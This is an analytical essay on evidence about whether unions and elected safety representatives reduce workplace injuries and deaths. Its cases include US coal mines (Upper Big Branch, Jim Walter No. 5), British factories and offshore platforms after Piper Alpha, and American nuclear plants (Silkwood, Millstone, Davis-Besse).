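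The benefit also appeared late. The ratio for traumatic injuries was 0.921 from 1993 to 1998, close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. It fell to 0.669 from 1999 to 2004 and was 0.686 from 2005 to 2010. The ratio for deaths in that last period was 0.552, which was not statistically significant. Only 65 union mines remained in the data by then, so even a large benefit might not have reached significance.

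Union and non-union mines may differ in ways the data don't cover. For example, Morantz had no figures for the age or experience of the miners at each mine. Comparing the same mine with and without a union would remove some of these differences, but only 164 mines changed status. Among them, the ratio for deaths was 0.381, similar to the main results, while the ratio for traumatic injuries was 0.896, which could have been due to chance. Morantz gives these figures little weight because more than half of these mines had some other upheaval at about the same time, such as a new owner or a collapse in production. She explains in a note published with her tables that the Department of Energy doesn't let her share its data on which mines were unionised, which makes her work hard for others to check.

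The study records only whether a mine had a union, not what the safety committee reported or whether managers listened, so it can't show that better communication about hazards saved lives. More intensive MSHA inspections of union mines could instead explain the safety benefit, but the difference in inspections was greatest at small mines, and the benefit was greatest at large ones.

Morantz thinks the union more likely needed time to train people to use their rights well. After Rich Trumka became president in 1982, the UMWA put money into training committee members, and by the early 1990s it was also setting up training programmes in its local branches. A union official told her that building a strong safety culture can take a generation. She still found a benefit when she applied a method like Appleton and Baker's to her own data, so their different result may be due partly to the mines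 of 1978 and not only to a weaker method. If so, a new union or staff association might have little effect on safety for years.

### Upper Big Branch, a mine without a union

Official investigators have examined in detail what miners knew before two disasters in the years Morantz studied. An explosion killed 29 people at Upper Big Branch in 2010, and two explosions killed 13 at Jim Walter Resources No. 5, a union mine in Alabama, in 2001. Neither disaster explains the difference in deaths between union and non-union mines, since leaving out both changes the raw ratio only from 0.48 to about 0.44.

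On 5 April 2010 a coal-cutting machine ignited methane at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The flame spread to coal dust that had built up throughout the mine. Mines normally prevent this by covering coal dust with rock dust, usually crushed limestone, which doesn't burn. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) found that basic safety measures would have prevented the disaster.

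At least six people had noticed that something was wrong with the air that day, according to *Upper Big Branch*, the report of a panel appointed by the state's governor (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011). Two men sent to repair pumps felt almost no air moving when they entered the mine. A construction boss and two roof bolters saw dust blowing into the mine, although it had been blowing out the Thursday before. The man responsible for a conveyor belt felt the air at the coal face pick up and then die away.

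The roof bolters told their foreman that the air was going the wrong way. He said he would figure it out, walked away and never came back to them. The air was still going the wrong way when their crew left at about 2.55 p.m., and the mine exploded about seven minutes later.

A safety representative might have put these scattered, ambiguous signs together, but Massey made that difficult by telling miners little about conditions outside their own area. Even some foremen didn't know how the air was supposed to travel. Nobody can say whether pooling the reports would have led anyone to the methane in time.

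Managers punished people who acted on such concerns. When one foreman found too little air on his section, he kept his crew from cutting coal for about an hour until the problem was fixed. The next day a vice-president of the subsidiary suspended him for three days for "poor work performance". Another foreman, who later died in the explosion, told his wife that he had shut down his section for lack of air and was told to "get it in the coal". A union could have given the miners under these foremen a committee with its own power to stop work, though it might not have protected the foremen directly, because American bargaining units normally exclude supervisors.

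The miners could also call a free MSHA hotline that took anonymous complaints, or Massey's own line, which miners said they were afraid to use. In the roughly four years before the explosion, MSHA received no complaints about underground conditions at Upper Big Branch. The miners had the same legal protection from retaliation as union miners, but it seems they didn't trust it enough to complain.

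Massey also made it expensive for miners to leave. Some signed agreements that gave them extra pay and bonuses for staying three years. A miner who left early, or whom the company dismissed for poor performance, had to pay back all the extra money, including the part already taken in tax. He also couldn't work for a competitor within 90 miles. In Hirschman's terms, the company discouraged both voice and exit.

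When MSHA audited Massey's Upper Big Branch mine after the explosion, it found twice as many accidents in 2009 as the mine had reported. This cast doubt on the claim by Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, that the company had cut its rate of lost-time accidents by 90 per cent. A board outside the bathhouse listed reportable injuries with space for the injured miner's name, which McAteer and colleagues thought could pressure people into playing down their injuries.

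Massey was probably not a typical non-union operator, and its record raises a problem for Morantz's study. If the companies that spend least on safety also work hardest to keep unions out, her comparison overstates the effect of unions on safety by including differences between employers. She considers this plausible but knows of no earlier research confirming it. Most scholars expect the opposite bias, because dangerous mines are more likely to unionise.

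### Jim Walter No. 5, a mine with a union

The United Mine Workers of America strongly criticised both the company and MSHA in its report on the No. 5 disaster. MSHA (2003) reviewed its inspectors' conduct in *Internal Review of MSHA's Actions*. Each organisation had a reputation to defend, so the points they agree on deserve the most trust.

Cooperation between management and the union had helped at No. 5. In 1995 the mine had 66 lost-time accidents, and MSHA cited it 512 times. A manager then began meeting the union monthly to plan safer practices, and by 1997 accidents had fallen to 27 and citations to 289, although the union thinks softer enforcement also played a part. A new manager cut the programme back in 1999, saying that it did nothing for productivity and that the mine was next in line to close. That year MSHA cited the mine 613 times, the third most of any coal mine in the country.

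In August 2000 management agreed to let the union's committee inspect the mine continuously. Over the next 13 months the committee submitted about 2,350 work orders for corrections, or roughly six a day. Committee members estimated that the company dealt with 80 to 90 per cent of them. The talk of closure evidently hadn't stopped the union from raising problems, although most small repairs would hardly have threatened anyone's job.

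But the work orders were only recommendations, and management soon stopped taking part in the joint inspections. According to MSHA, most of the orders concerned minor maintenance, and comparatively few concerned coal dust or methane. The committee may have got used to the mine's worst hazards, as Vaughan's work on the space shuttle would suggest. But it had not missed them entirely, since one order, which the union lists as not completed, was for rock dust in the passages carrying fresh air into 4 Section, where both explosions later began.

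The committee's power to close a section applied to imminent dangers, so it was poorly suited to coal dust, which builds up a little on every shift. The law should have dealt with the dust. In the three weeks before the disaster, MSHA cited the mine ten times for a total of nearly four miles of dust. But inspectors had classed most earlier dust violations as minor, which usually meant a $55 fine, and they often returned late to check on repairs. When the mine exploded, 31 citations were past their deadlines.

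Less than a week before the explosions, the chairman of the union's committee asked an MSHA supervisor for more inspections because of methane and poor ventilation on the longwall, where a machine cuts coal along a single long face. According to the union, the supervisor said he was short of inspectors but would try. He later said he didn't recall hearing about ventilation. On 20 September an inspector arrived to check that the longwall's electrical equipment couldn't ignite gas. The company phoned the same supervisor to say it needed to keep the longwall running, and he sent the inspector elsewhere.

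The regulator appears to have ignored a warning, but that probably didn't cause the disaster, which began in another part of the mine. The inspector went to 4 Section instead and took eight dust samples. Four failed, but the laboratory did not return the results until after the explosions.

A day after that visit, a coordinator in 4 Section heard a noise in the roof and saw a crack and dripping water. He had about 16 long bolts installed, but many of them never reached solid rock. On Sunday 23 September an examiner reported that the roof was still moving, and a foreman sent men to build timber supports. At about 5.20 p.m. the roof fell on a large battery, which ignited methane. People had noticed this hazard, reported it and tried to fix it, but the repair wasn't good enough.

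The first explosion left one injured man unable to move, and about a dozen miners set off to help. Managers did not evacuate the mine, and the miners who went back into 4 Section had no gas detectors. The second explosion, fueled mainly by coal dust, came 55 minutes after the first and caused most of the deaths, killing at least 12 men. MSHA blamed most of the deaths on poor emergency management, according to EHS Today's *MSHA* (2002), and used a rarely invoked power to impose new evacuation rules on all underground coal mines. The company had also failed to hold the fire drills that the law required every 90 days.

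Although the two mines differed in union status, managers at both recorded some hazards in a second set of books and left them out of the official ones that inspectors relied on. At No. 5, MSHA instructors had told people that a second set was acceptable as long as every hazard also went into the official records. Some inspectors knew that No. 5 had a second set, but none of them acted on it.

The injury figures also showed no sign of the coming disaster. The lost-time injury rate at No. 5 was 5.66 per 200,000 hours worked in the first quarter of 2001 and 4.27 in the second, well below the national rate of 8.43 for 2000. A mine can get better at preventing the common injuries that make up most of these figures while the conditions for an explosion build up.

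After the disaster, the union gave the company a list of 18 safety improvements and pressed for them before the mine resumed production. It won a second communications system, more methane monitoring and stronger roof supports around battery-charging stations. The new emergency plan forbids miners to go to the scene of an accident unless someone in charge asks them to, and every crew that responds must carry a gas detector. The union wanted each crew to carry several in case one failed, but it didn't get them.

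## Safety representatives in factories and offshore oil

The coal studies compare unionised mines with non-union mines. Many workplaces have elected safety representatives or a committee but no union. If these work as well as union representatives do, workers could get most of the protection without organising a union. In Britain, unions have appointed safety representatives in factories since 1978, and the whole workforce has elected them on offshore oil platforms since 1989.

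### From the Robens report to the 1977 regulations

In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, reported on Britain's workplace safety laws. It thought there were too many detailed rules, and that they encouraged people to leave safety to inspectors. It wanted employers and workers to manage safety together, and the law to require employers to consult their staff, but it did not specify how they should do so.

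Beaumont and Leopold recount in *A failure of voluntarism* (1982) that attempts to set up joint safety committees voluntarily had failed, and legislation followed. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 provided for both elected and union-appointed representatives, but Parliament removed the provision for elected ones a year later. The 1977 regulations, which took effect in October 1978, allowed only recognised unions to appoint representatives.

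A union's representatives can inspect the workplace every three months and after a serious accident. They can investigate hazards and colleagues' complaints, and get paid time off for this work and for training. The employer must consult them, and must set up a safety committee if two of them ask for one in writing.

Workers without a recognised union had no equivalent of union safety representatives until 1996. Employers must now consult these workers too, but can choose to do so directly or through an elected representative, according to Brightmine's *Employee representation and consultation Regulations*. Elected representatives onshore lack the legal right to inspect. British factories with union representatives therefore differ from those with elected representatives in both union presence and the representatives' powers, so a simple comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

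### The claim that union committees halve injuries

In 1990 a national survey of British workplaces asked for the first time about both injuries and safety arrangements at each site. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used it to study 432 private manufacturing plants. They sorted the plants into eight groups by how they handled safety, then compared injury rates after adjusting for factors such as size, industry, region and the share of manual workers.

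Their paper became the standard evidence for union safety representatives in Britain. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) repeated the analysis on the same survey in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* and got very different numbers. The table gives the estimated injuries per 1,000 employees for the most common arrangements, with the number of plants in brackets.

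| Who handled safety | Reilly, Paci and Holl | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 (67) | 5.1 (74) |
| Safety committee, unions chose all worker members | 4.9 (114) | 4.5 (111) |
| Safety committee, unions chose some | 7.2 (100) | 4.8 (99) |
| Safety committee, unions chose none | 5.7 (61) | 4.1 (60) |

Official documents cited the 1995 paper for the finding that workplaces with union representatives and joint committees had over 50 per cent fewer injuries than those with no consultation. By 2003 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, was saying that workplaces with union safety committees had injury rates 50 per cent lower "than average". The paper doesn't support this much larger claim. The rate in workplaces with union committees was 4.9 injuries per 1,000, about 8 per cent below the manufacturing average of 5.3. The TUC, the federation of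 British unions, also used the 1995 research as evidence in *The Union Effect*.

Even the original figures provide little evidence about whether workers need a union. Workplaces whose committees had no union-chosen members had only 0.8 more injuries per 1,000 than those whose committees were filled by unions, a small gap compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. Reilly, Paci and Holl used the result to argue for compulsory committees in non-union workplaces.

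In the repeat analysis, neither kind of committee was significantly better than management alone. The only arrangement that was significantly better was a general committee with some union-chosen members, which existed at 12 plants. Nichols and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the original sample exactly, and small differences in which plants it included were enough to change the results. They blame this on trying to estimate the effects of more than 40 variables from too small a sample of plants. A typical plant had about 270 employees and could be expected to have one or two injuries a year. One extra injury would raise its rate by 3.7 per 1,000 employees, enough to cancel most of the reduction that the 1995 paper attributed to committees.

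### What survives

Nichols and colleagues then merged all the forms of consultation into one group. Plants with some form of worker representation had an estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000, against 3.4 in plants where management decided alone. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the 1998 survey, which used a wider definition of injury, the gap was 0.7 on a base of 16.3 and could easily have been due to chance.

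The estimated effect in the 1998 data was larger when the analysis allowed for the possibility that danger may lead workers to seek a union or committee. This analysis replaced each plant's actual arrangements with a prediction based on its other characteristics, including pay. It estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without. The direction of the difference is interesting, but I would not rely on its size, because both figures are far above the 16 per 1,000 that the survey recorded for manufacturing as a whole, and pay may itself reflect how dangerous a job is.

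Tasiran, Nichols and Walters later returned to the 1990 data with better statistical methods. In *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007), they concluded that plants did better where unions had a say in safety committees and where there were representatives. Studies of the 1998 survey had mixed results. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found that unions are more common in accident-prone workplaces and reduce injuries there, while Fenn and Ashby (2001) found more reported injuries and illnesses where there were unions and committees.

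The factory evidence modestly supports the view that safety is better when management doesn't handle it alone. It gives weaker support to the view that unions add a further benefit, and none to the claim that unions halve injuries.

### Why most studies find no clear effect

The British results are typical. Morantz reviewed research from several countries in *The Elusive Union Safety Effect* (2009). Union members knew more about their legal rights, but few studies found that injuries fell, and a sizable number found more injuries in unionized workplaces.

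Morantz thinks most of the likely errors in measuring unions' effect on injuries make unions look worse than they are, and these errors can add up. Suppose a union cuts injuries by 20 per cent, but workers mostly form unions at sites that were 30 per cent more dangerous to begin with. The union sites will then have 4 per cent more injuries than the others. If union members also report 90 per cent of their injuries and other workers report 70 per cent, the union sites will have 34 per cent more recorded injuries. A researcher who can't measure the original danger or the reporting rates would wrongly conclude that the union had increased injuries.

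Other errors would make unions look better for safety than they are. Workers who care most about safety may seek out union jobs, and an injured member with good health insurance may use it rather than claim workers' compensation, which keeps the injury out of the data. Morantz thinks these errors matter less, partly because workers' compensation covers all medical costs and replaces some lost wages, so few people have reason to avoid it.

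Most studies also record only whether a union is present, so a branch with trained representatives who inspect every month counts the same as one that never discusses safety. Morantz would rather compare union workplaces with each other to find out which activities work, and she urges unions to bring in independent researchers before a new programme starts. Some of the research she cites suggests that joint committees work better where there is a union, but that research includes the 1995 British paper.

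### Getting the inspector in

The effect of unions on inspections is easier to measure, because the regulator keeps records. David Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) compared union and non-union American factories using data from 1985. OSHA was more likely to inspect the union factories, and a worker representative was more likely to accompany the inspector. The union factories also received more citations and larger penalties. Unions may not have caused these differences, since dangerous factories might attract both unions and inspectors.

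Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (2022), avoided much of this problem by studying close elections. American workers usually gain a union by voting for one, and a workplace where the union narrowly won should closely resemble one where it narrowly lost. Their data covered 31,052 workplaces that voted between 1985 and 2009.

A narrow union election win led to about 7 extra inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. All of the increase came from inspections that followed complaints, rather than those OSHA scheduled itself. Union representatives were also about 27 percentage points more likely to take part in an inspection. Inspectors were no more likely to find a violation, but when they did, they tended to find more violations or worse ones.

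The number of elections jumps at the 50 per cent threshold, which suggests that companies or unions influenced some of the closest results, so Sojourner and Yang also adjusted for each workplace's record before the vote. With that adjustment, their study is the best recent evidence that unions take concerns to someone with the power to act, and that the regulator does act.

Sojourner and Yang found no significant change in injuries, but they put little weight on this result because OSHA's database held only a quarter to a third of workplace deaths. Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2018) had better accident data for a similar comparison and also found no effect. But only about half of the unions that win an election sign a first contract, so both studies include many unions that never became established. The coal results suggest that even an established union may need years to affect safety.

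### What people knew on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental Petroleum. Explosions and fire destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had taken a relief valve off a pump, and the evening shift, which started at six, didn't know. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the operators tried to start the pump and that fuel escaped where the valve had been.

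People had known about other faults for longer. Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, gathered examples from press accounts of the inquiry, before Cullen reported. Four months before the disaster, Occidental's facilities engineering manager described the platform's fire defences as "useless" in a memo to the company. Its loss prevention manager said that the water system often didn't work and that the company had been warned about it. These managers were writing to their own company, so a lack of status can't fully explain why it didn't act.

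The same loss prevention manager said that two men had smelled gas the day before the explosion. One of them, a welder, refused to light his torch, and a safety officer eventually let him stop. The smell probably had nothing to do with the disaster, because the valve came off only the next day. Occidental's press office later said that a foreman on the platform had heard reports of gas leaks but that nobody onshore had.

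Piper Alpha was one of the few North Sea platforms with a union recognition agreement, but recognition without legal powers evidently wasn't enough to make its safety committee work. The committee's two union representatives resigned in disgust in 1983 because it was so ineffective. The 1977 regulations didn't apply offshore, so the representatives had no legal right to inspect or investigate and depended on what the company allowed.

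An agreement with Occidental would also not have covered most of the people on board, because only 37 of the crew of 223 worked for the company and the rest worked for contractors. Tombs cites evidence that offshore workers kept quiet about safety for fear of not getting another job in the industry.

### Why the workforce elects offshore representatives

In June 1989, before Cullen had finished his inquiry, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament that new regulations would let every offshore worker, including contractors' employees, contribute to safety through elected representatives (Hansard, 1989).

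*The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* give offshore safety representatives paid time off for their duties and training, and require the platform's owner to set up a safety committee. Representatives can investigate hazards, dangerous occurrences and the causes of accidents. Each represents no more than 40 people and can contact HSE directly, according to *The SI971 Elected Safety Representative*, a guide from the industry safety body Step Change in Safety. Their powers are therefore much closer to those of union representatives in factories than to those of elected representatives there.

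The unions wanted the right to appoint safety representatives offshore, as they had onshore. They argued that representatives needed the backing and confidence a union gives, according to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*. But only a recognised union can appoint representatives under the 1977 rules, and Tombs lists Mobil, Amoco, Conoco, BP and Britoil among the companies that refused unions on their platforms. Shell recognised unions, though not for safety. Extending the rules unchanged would have left most platforms without representatives.

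Cullen accepted this argument. According to Hansard, the minister Lord Cavendish told the House of Lords that Cullen thought union appointment could be of some benefit, mainly because a union's backing would help representatives resist pressure. But Cullen thought limited union recognition offshore made it undesirable to switch to the 1977 approach, and he supported a review of the elected system within two years. HSE's *Play your part!* quotes his recommendation that the regulator, operators and contractors should encourage the workforce to get involved in safety.

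This is somewhat circular, since the companies' refusal to recognise unions became the reason for giving unions no role. Unions could have appointed representatives at companies that recognised them, with the workforce electing representatives elsewhere. Britain adopted roughly that arrangement onshore in 1996.

The pressure Cullen had in mind was still a concern after his report. The MP Robert Hughes told the Commons that people had been elected to safety committees and then suddenly lost their jobs. The minister had promised to take up specific cases, according to Hansard's *Offshore Installations*. In 1992 Parliament passed a law to protect offshore safety representatives from victimisation.

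### How the elected representatives have done

HSE checked 41 offshore installations in 2010 to see whether companies were following the 1989 regulations. SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011) reports that 35 of them generally complied with the rules on safety committees. HSE sent formal letters demanding improvements after 18 inspections, and it gave verbal advice at 16 of the other 23 installations. Some representatives hadn't had basic training.

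Consultation was the weak point. In 13 cases representatives felt the company informed them instead of consulting them, and in 10 more they said it consulted them but could do it better. HSE also found, as the TUC noted, that representatives made limited use of their powers.

HSE called the results encouraging. Energy Voice reported that Jake Molloy of the RMT, a union with offshore members, saw an almost universal failure to consult and said only five of the 41 platforms met all of HSE's standards. He proposed better training for representatives. An expert panel that reviewed British offshore safety after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster also recommended training beyond the legal minimum.

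These inspections checked whether companies obeyed the regulations but didn't measure whether workers were safer. They also couldn't compare elected representatives with union-appointed ones, because there were none of the latter offshore. A union might have made the elected representatives bolder, but its backing doesn't guarantee that a company will listen. At Jim Walter No. 5, a union committee submitted thousands of work orders, and management still stopped joining its inspections.

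### The Norwegian power to stop work

Under Norway's Working Environment Act, an elected safety delegate can halt work without the employer's agreement if the delegate believes there is an immediate danger to life or health that nobody can avert in another way. The work stays halted until the government inspectorate decides whether it may continue. The delegate must tell the employer at once and stop no more work than seems necessary, but isn't liable for the employer's losses. Tombs contrasts this right with practice in the British North Sea, where stopping a job depended on the boldness of individuals like the welder on Piper Alpha.

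Norwegian law gives safety delegates the power to stop dangerous work, which the United Mine Workers' committees have only by contract. If a delegate misjudges the danger, the inspectorate can order work to resume.

Letting safety delegates stop work can be expensive. Piper Alpha produced about 167,000 barrels of oil a day in 1987, worth around $3 million at the prices of the time, and a delegate who halted production by mistake could have delayed all of it. But most dangerous jobs are much smaller, and stopping a welder for an hour costs very little. The number of stoppages would also be a poor measure of whether the power works, because managers who know that a delegate can halt a job have a reason to fix the problem first.

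The power to stop dangerous work would have helped with only some of what was wrong on Piper Alpha. A delegate could have halted all welding when two men smelled gas, without waiting for a safety officer's permission. But the power would not have covered the defective fire defences, which were not an immediate danger until there was a fire, and nobody could have used it to stop the work on the pump without knowing that the valve was missing.

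## Nuclear plants and the employee concerns system

American nuclear plants give individual workers more ways to report danger than mines or oil platforms do. A worker can use the company's problem-reporting system, a separate office that bypasses the worker's managers, or the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Many nuclear workers belong to unions, but unions have no formal part in this system. The industry is therefore a good test of how well individual reporting can work when a powerful regulator supports it.

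Most of the system dates from after 1974, when workers at a fuel plant in Oklahoma took their concerns to the government through their union.

### Karen Silkwood and the Kerr-McGee plant

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory technician at Kerr-McGee's plant near Crescent, Oklahoma, which made uranium pellets and plutonium fuel rods. The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union represented the workforce, but it was weak. In 1972 workers began a ten-week strike over working conditions, which the company broke, and by September 1974 some employees were petitioning to remove the union. Silkwood had been elected that August to the local branch's three-person bargaining committee, where her duties included investigating health and safety.

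On 26 September the committee went to Washington to see Tony Mazzocchi, the union's legislative director. Mazzocchi later recalled that Silkwood was surprised to learn that plutonium was linked to cancer. The union arranged for two scientists from the University of Minnesota to speak to the workforce, and about a hundred people came. It also took the committee to the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, and put Silkwood in touch with a reporter at the New York Times. The local branch could probably have written to the regulator by itself, but it would have struggled to describe a danger its members didn't understand.

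In October the workers voted 80 to 61 to keep the union. On three consecutive days in early November, monitoring found plutonium on Silkwood's body. On the third day, the company's health staff also found it in her apartment. On 13 November she left a union meeting to drive to Oklahoma City, where she was to meet the reporter and a union official. Her car left the road and hit a concrete culvert, killing her.

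The highway patrol concluded that Silkwood had fallen asleep at the wheel, and the coroner found a sedative in her blood. An investigator hired by the union thought that she had been awake and that another vehicle had hit her car from behind. He pointed to fresh dents at the back of the car, though an earlier mishap or the tow truck might have caused them. A colleague swore that she had been carrying proof of falsified records. GAO (1975), the auditing arm of Congress, reported that a federal inspector who checked the car for radiation saw some papers but couldn't describe what was in them. Her boyfriend later received papers about health and safety, and the union alleged that others were missing.

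The source of the plutonium is also disputed. Federal investigators concluded that it probably didn't come from an accident in the plant, and that plutonium had got into two of Silkwood's urine and faecal samples after she produced them. She believed that someone working for Kerr-McGee had contaminated her, while managers alleged that she had contaminated herself to embarrass the company. Kerr-McGee eventually paid her family $1.38 million without admitting liability.

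### What investigators confirmed

The evidence about conditions at the plant is much stronger than the evidence about Karen Silkwood's death. Federal investigators examined 39 union allegations about working conditions and found at least some substance in 20. Only three of those involved violations. Kerr-McGee had used plutonium metal, which its licence didn't allow, had twice exceeded the safe limit for plutonium in a sealed glovebox, and had failed to report within 24 hours a spill that took 40 hours to clean up. The other 17 broke no specific safety rule that the regulator enforced, so a reporting system that accepted only rule violations would have excluded most of the workers' well-founded concerns.

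An NRC file on Kerr-McGee records that the company violated rules for preventing an accidental chain reaction many times over two years, although the file also notes some improvement.

The union also alleged that supervisors and employees had falsified quality records for the fuel rods. This would mainly have endangered people near the reactor that would use the rods, not the union's members. One analyst admitted touching up photographic negatives of welds with a felt-tip pen. He said the marks he covered came from the darkroom and were not weld defects. A government task force concluded that the rods met requirements and that the union's quality allegations were unsubstantiated.

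That task force belonged to the agency buying the rods. Kerr-McGee was one of only two suppliers, and its price was about 20 per cent lower than the other's. The day after the agency set up the task force, Kerr-McGee wrote that it wanted no further contracts unless it was either charged or cleared. When GAO asked, the task force's members said the letter had not influenced them.

In January 1975 the union accused Kerr-McGee of punishing workers who had complained. It said the company had asked employees to take lie-detector tests, moved several to an isolated warehouse, dismissed a former union committeeman and given the branch chairman the dirtiest job in the plant. The National Labor Relations Board, which polices unfair treatment of union members, dropped its inquiry to avoid interfering with the FBI. When GAO reported, the FBI investigation into harassment was still under consideration.

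The best argument for distrusting the union comes from a note in which one regulator listed the petition, the vote and the start of contract talks, and suggested that employees may have timed their allegations to make management look bad. Nobody had raised any of the allegations at the monthly safety meetings between the company and the union, or through the grievance procedure. Mazzocchi also recalled telling Silkwood that proof of doctored records could help the union "beat the company" and improve conditions.

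The union probably had mixed motives, but wanting a better contract does not make a worker's report of a spill false. Because the union was fighting to survive, it had reason both to look for hazards and to exaggerate them. Investigators could sort the true allegations from the rest, but only after someone had made them.

### How a worker reports a danger today

Workers at an American nuclear plant first report most problems through its corrective action programme, a system for logging and fixing faults in equipment and procedures. Those who don't want to go through managers can use the employee concerns programme, an office the company runs outside the normal chain of command. Workers can also go directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The chief nuclear officer at the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut described these three routes in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety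 performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), and said every nuclear plant has a concerns programme.

The NRC calls a report from outside the agency an allegation, and a single allegation can include several concerns. The NRC may inspect the plant itself or ask the company for a response. If it can show that a concern is true, it counts the concern as substantiated.

A worker who complains of retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, must first offer facts suggesting that he or she raised a safety concern, that the employer then harmed the worker, that the people responsible knew about the concern, and that the concern was at least part of their reason. If the complaint meets this test, the NRC offers mediation or an investigation, which can take up to a year.

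The NRC can fine the employer but can't give a dismissed worker the job back. The worker must instead complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The complaint is normally due within 180 days. Congress added this protection in 1978. In Silkwood's time, the regulator's rules already forbade companies to punish workers who complained about radiation, but the Kerr-McGee case showed that it was unclear who would enforce them.

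Since publishing a policy in May 1996, the NRC has also expected companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". In such an environment, employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation, and the company reviews those concerns promptly, gives them the right priority, fixes any problems and tells the employee the outcome. Millstone was falling badly short of this standard in 1996.

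### Millstone and its failed concerns programme

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. In the early 1990s, some of its engineers objected to how it handled spent fuel, which is still hot after use and is stored under water. Their best-known complaint was that the company moved all of one reactor's fuel into its storage pool sooner after a shutdown than the safety analysis allowed.

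An NRC investigation examined the case of an engineer who raised concerns about spent fuel and a valve. The engineer told a manager that the company's answers were unsatisfactory and that the next step might be the NRC, but suggested that an independent review team might settle the matter. The manager did not respond to this suggestion. The engineer later wrote to him that the company's task force was not addressing these issues, and took the concerns to the concerns programme and the NRC.

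The company had evidence that its concerns programme didn't work. In January 1996 an internal study found that managers failed to resolve problems, struggled to admit mistakes and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), studies since 1991 had reached similar conclusions, but the company had not carried out their recommendations effectively. Senior executives had never given the programme enough support.

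The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone, which its reviewers took as a sign that employees couldn't get concerns resolved inside the company. The NRC had itself been receiving these complaints for years, and an advisory council in Connecticut criticised both it and the company for failing to respond to workers promptly and appropriately. In March 1996, Time magazine ran a cover story on the treatment of Millstone's employees.

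All three reactors were out of service by then or soon afterwards. In October the NRC ordered the company to fix its handling of concerns before restarting any reactor. The company also had to hire an independent overseer, approved by the NRC, whose staff had not been directly involved in the work they would check.

The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, had free access to the site. Its job included surveying employees, auditing the technical reviews of their concerns and checking how the company investigated harassment. At least quarterly, it reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not see its findings first. From May 1997 it also discussed progress with the company and the NRC at about a dozen public meetings near the plant.

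The order set no pass mark. Oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the original problems. In May 1998 the Commission agreed that the concerns programme and the working environment had improved enough for Unit 3 to restart, with the consultants still in place (NRC, 1999). It lifted the order early in 1999. In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, Diaz (1999) based his support for lifting it on seven months of good performance with little involvement from the consultants. Consultants' audits and NRC inspections continued afterwards.

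The repair of the concerns programme probably worked because the NRC could keep the reactors shut. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), from a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, says that lost revenue and repair costs nearly bankrupted the owner. The NRC's $2.1 million fine, a record at the time, was small by comparison. A union could have told the company in 1991 that the programme was failing, but the company's own studies already showed this. The company acted only when it had to fix the programme before it could sell electricity again.

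### Davis-Besse, where the evidence was in plain view

A plant can also fail to act on a hazard that many of its staff have seen. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. At the deepest point, only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurised water inside.

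Staff had photographed rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid in 2000, but the plant restarted without removing them all. Air monitor filters that had once lasted for weeks were also clogging with rust and acid so fast that staff changed them every day or two. People were used to boric acid from smaller leaks and assumed this was more of the same. For about a decade, managers had put off cutting holes in the structure around the lid to make inspection and cleaning easier.

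Another way to report the symptoms would have added little, as with the space shuttle faults that Vaughan studied. Someone needed to connect the deposits with the filters and insist on an explanation. A union inspector from another plant might have done that, but so might an NRC inspector. In late 2001, the NRC let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which NRC staff had wanted an inspection.

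In response, the NRC changed its inspection procedure in 2003. According to the revision history in the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), inspectors began to review each plant's problem reports more thoroughly and to check every two years on problems that had long gone unresolved and on lessons from other plants.

### What the allegation figures show

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The NRC substantiated 18 per cent of the allegations about reactors, at the bottom of a five-year range of 18 to 26 per cent. Some of the rest may have been true but lacked the evidence for the NRC to confirm them.

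Retaliation was the largest category of concern, and 41 per cent of the retaliation concerns at reactors passed the initial test for investigation. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not upheld any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, but it had closed only about a quarter of those that passed the test. In 83 per cent of the closed cases, the worker had withdrawn. Of 18 offers of mediation in 2024, eight led to an agreement to mediate, and the only settlement so far was of an older complaint.

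The number of allegations from people who work at a plant is hard to interpret. Stubben and Welch found that heavy use of a company's own hotline tends to be a good sign, but the NRC treats heavy use of its external channel as a possible sign that workers don't trust their managers. The table shows allegations from people on site, including anonymous ones.

| Site | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
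|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie, Florida | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Quad Cities, Illinois | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Millstone, Connecticut | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Vogtle's new reactors, Georgia | 24 | 38 | 28 | 5 | 4 |

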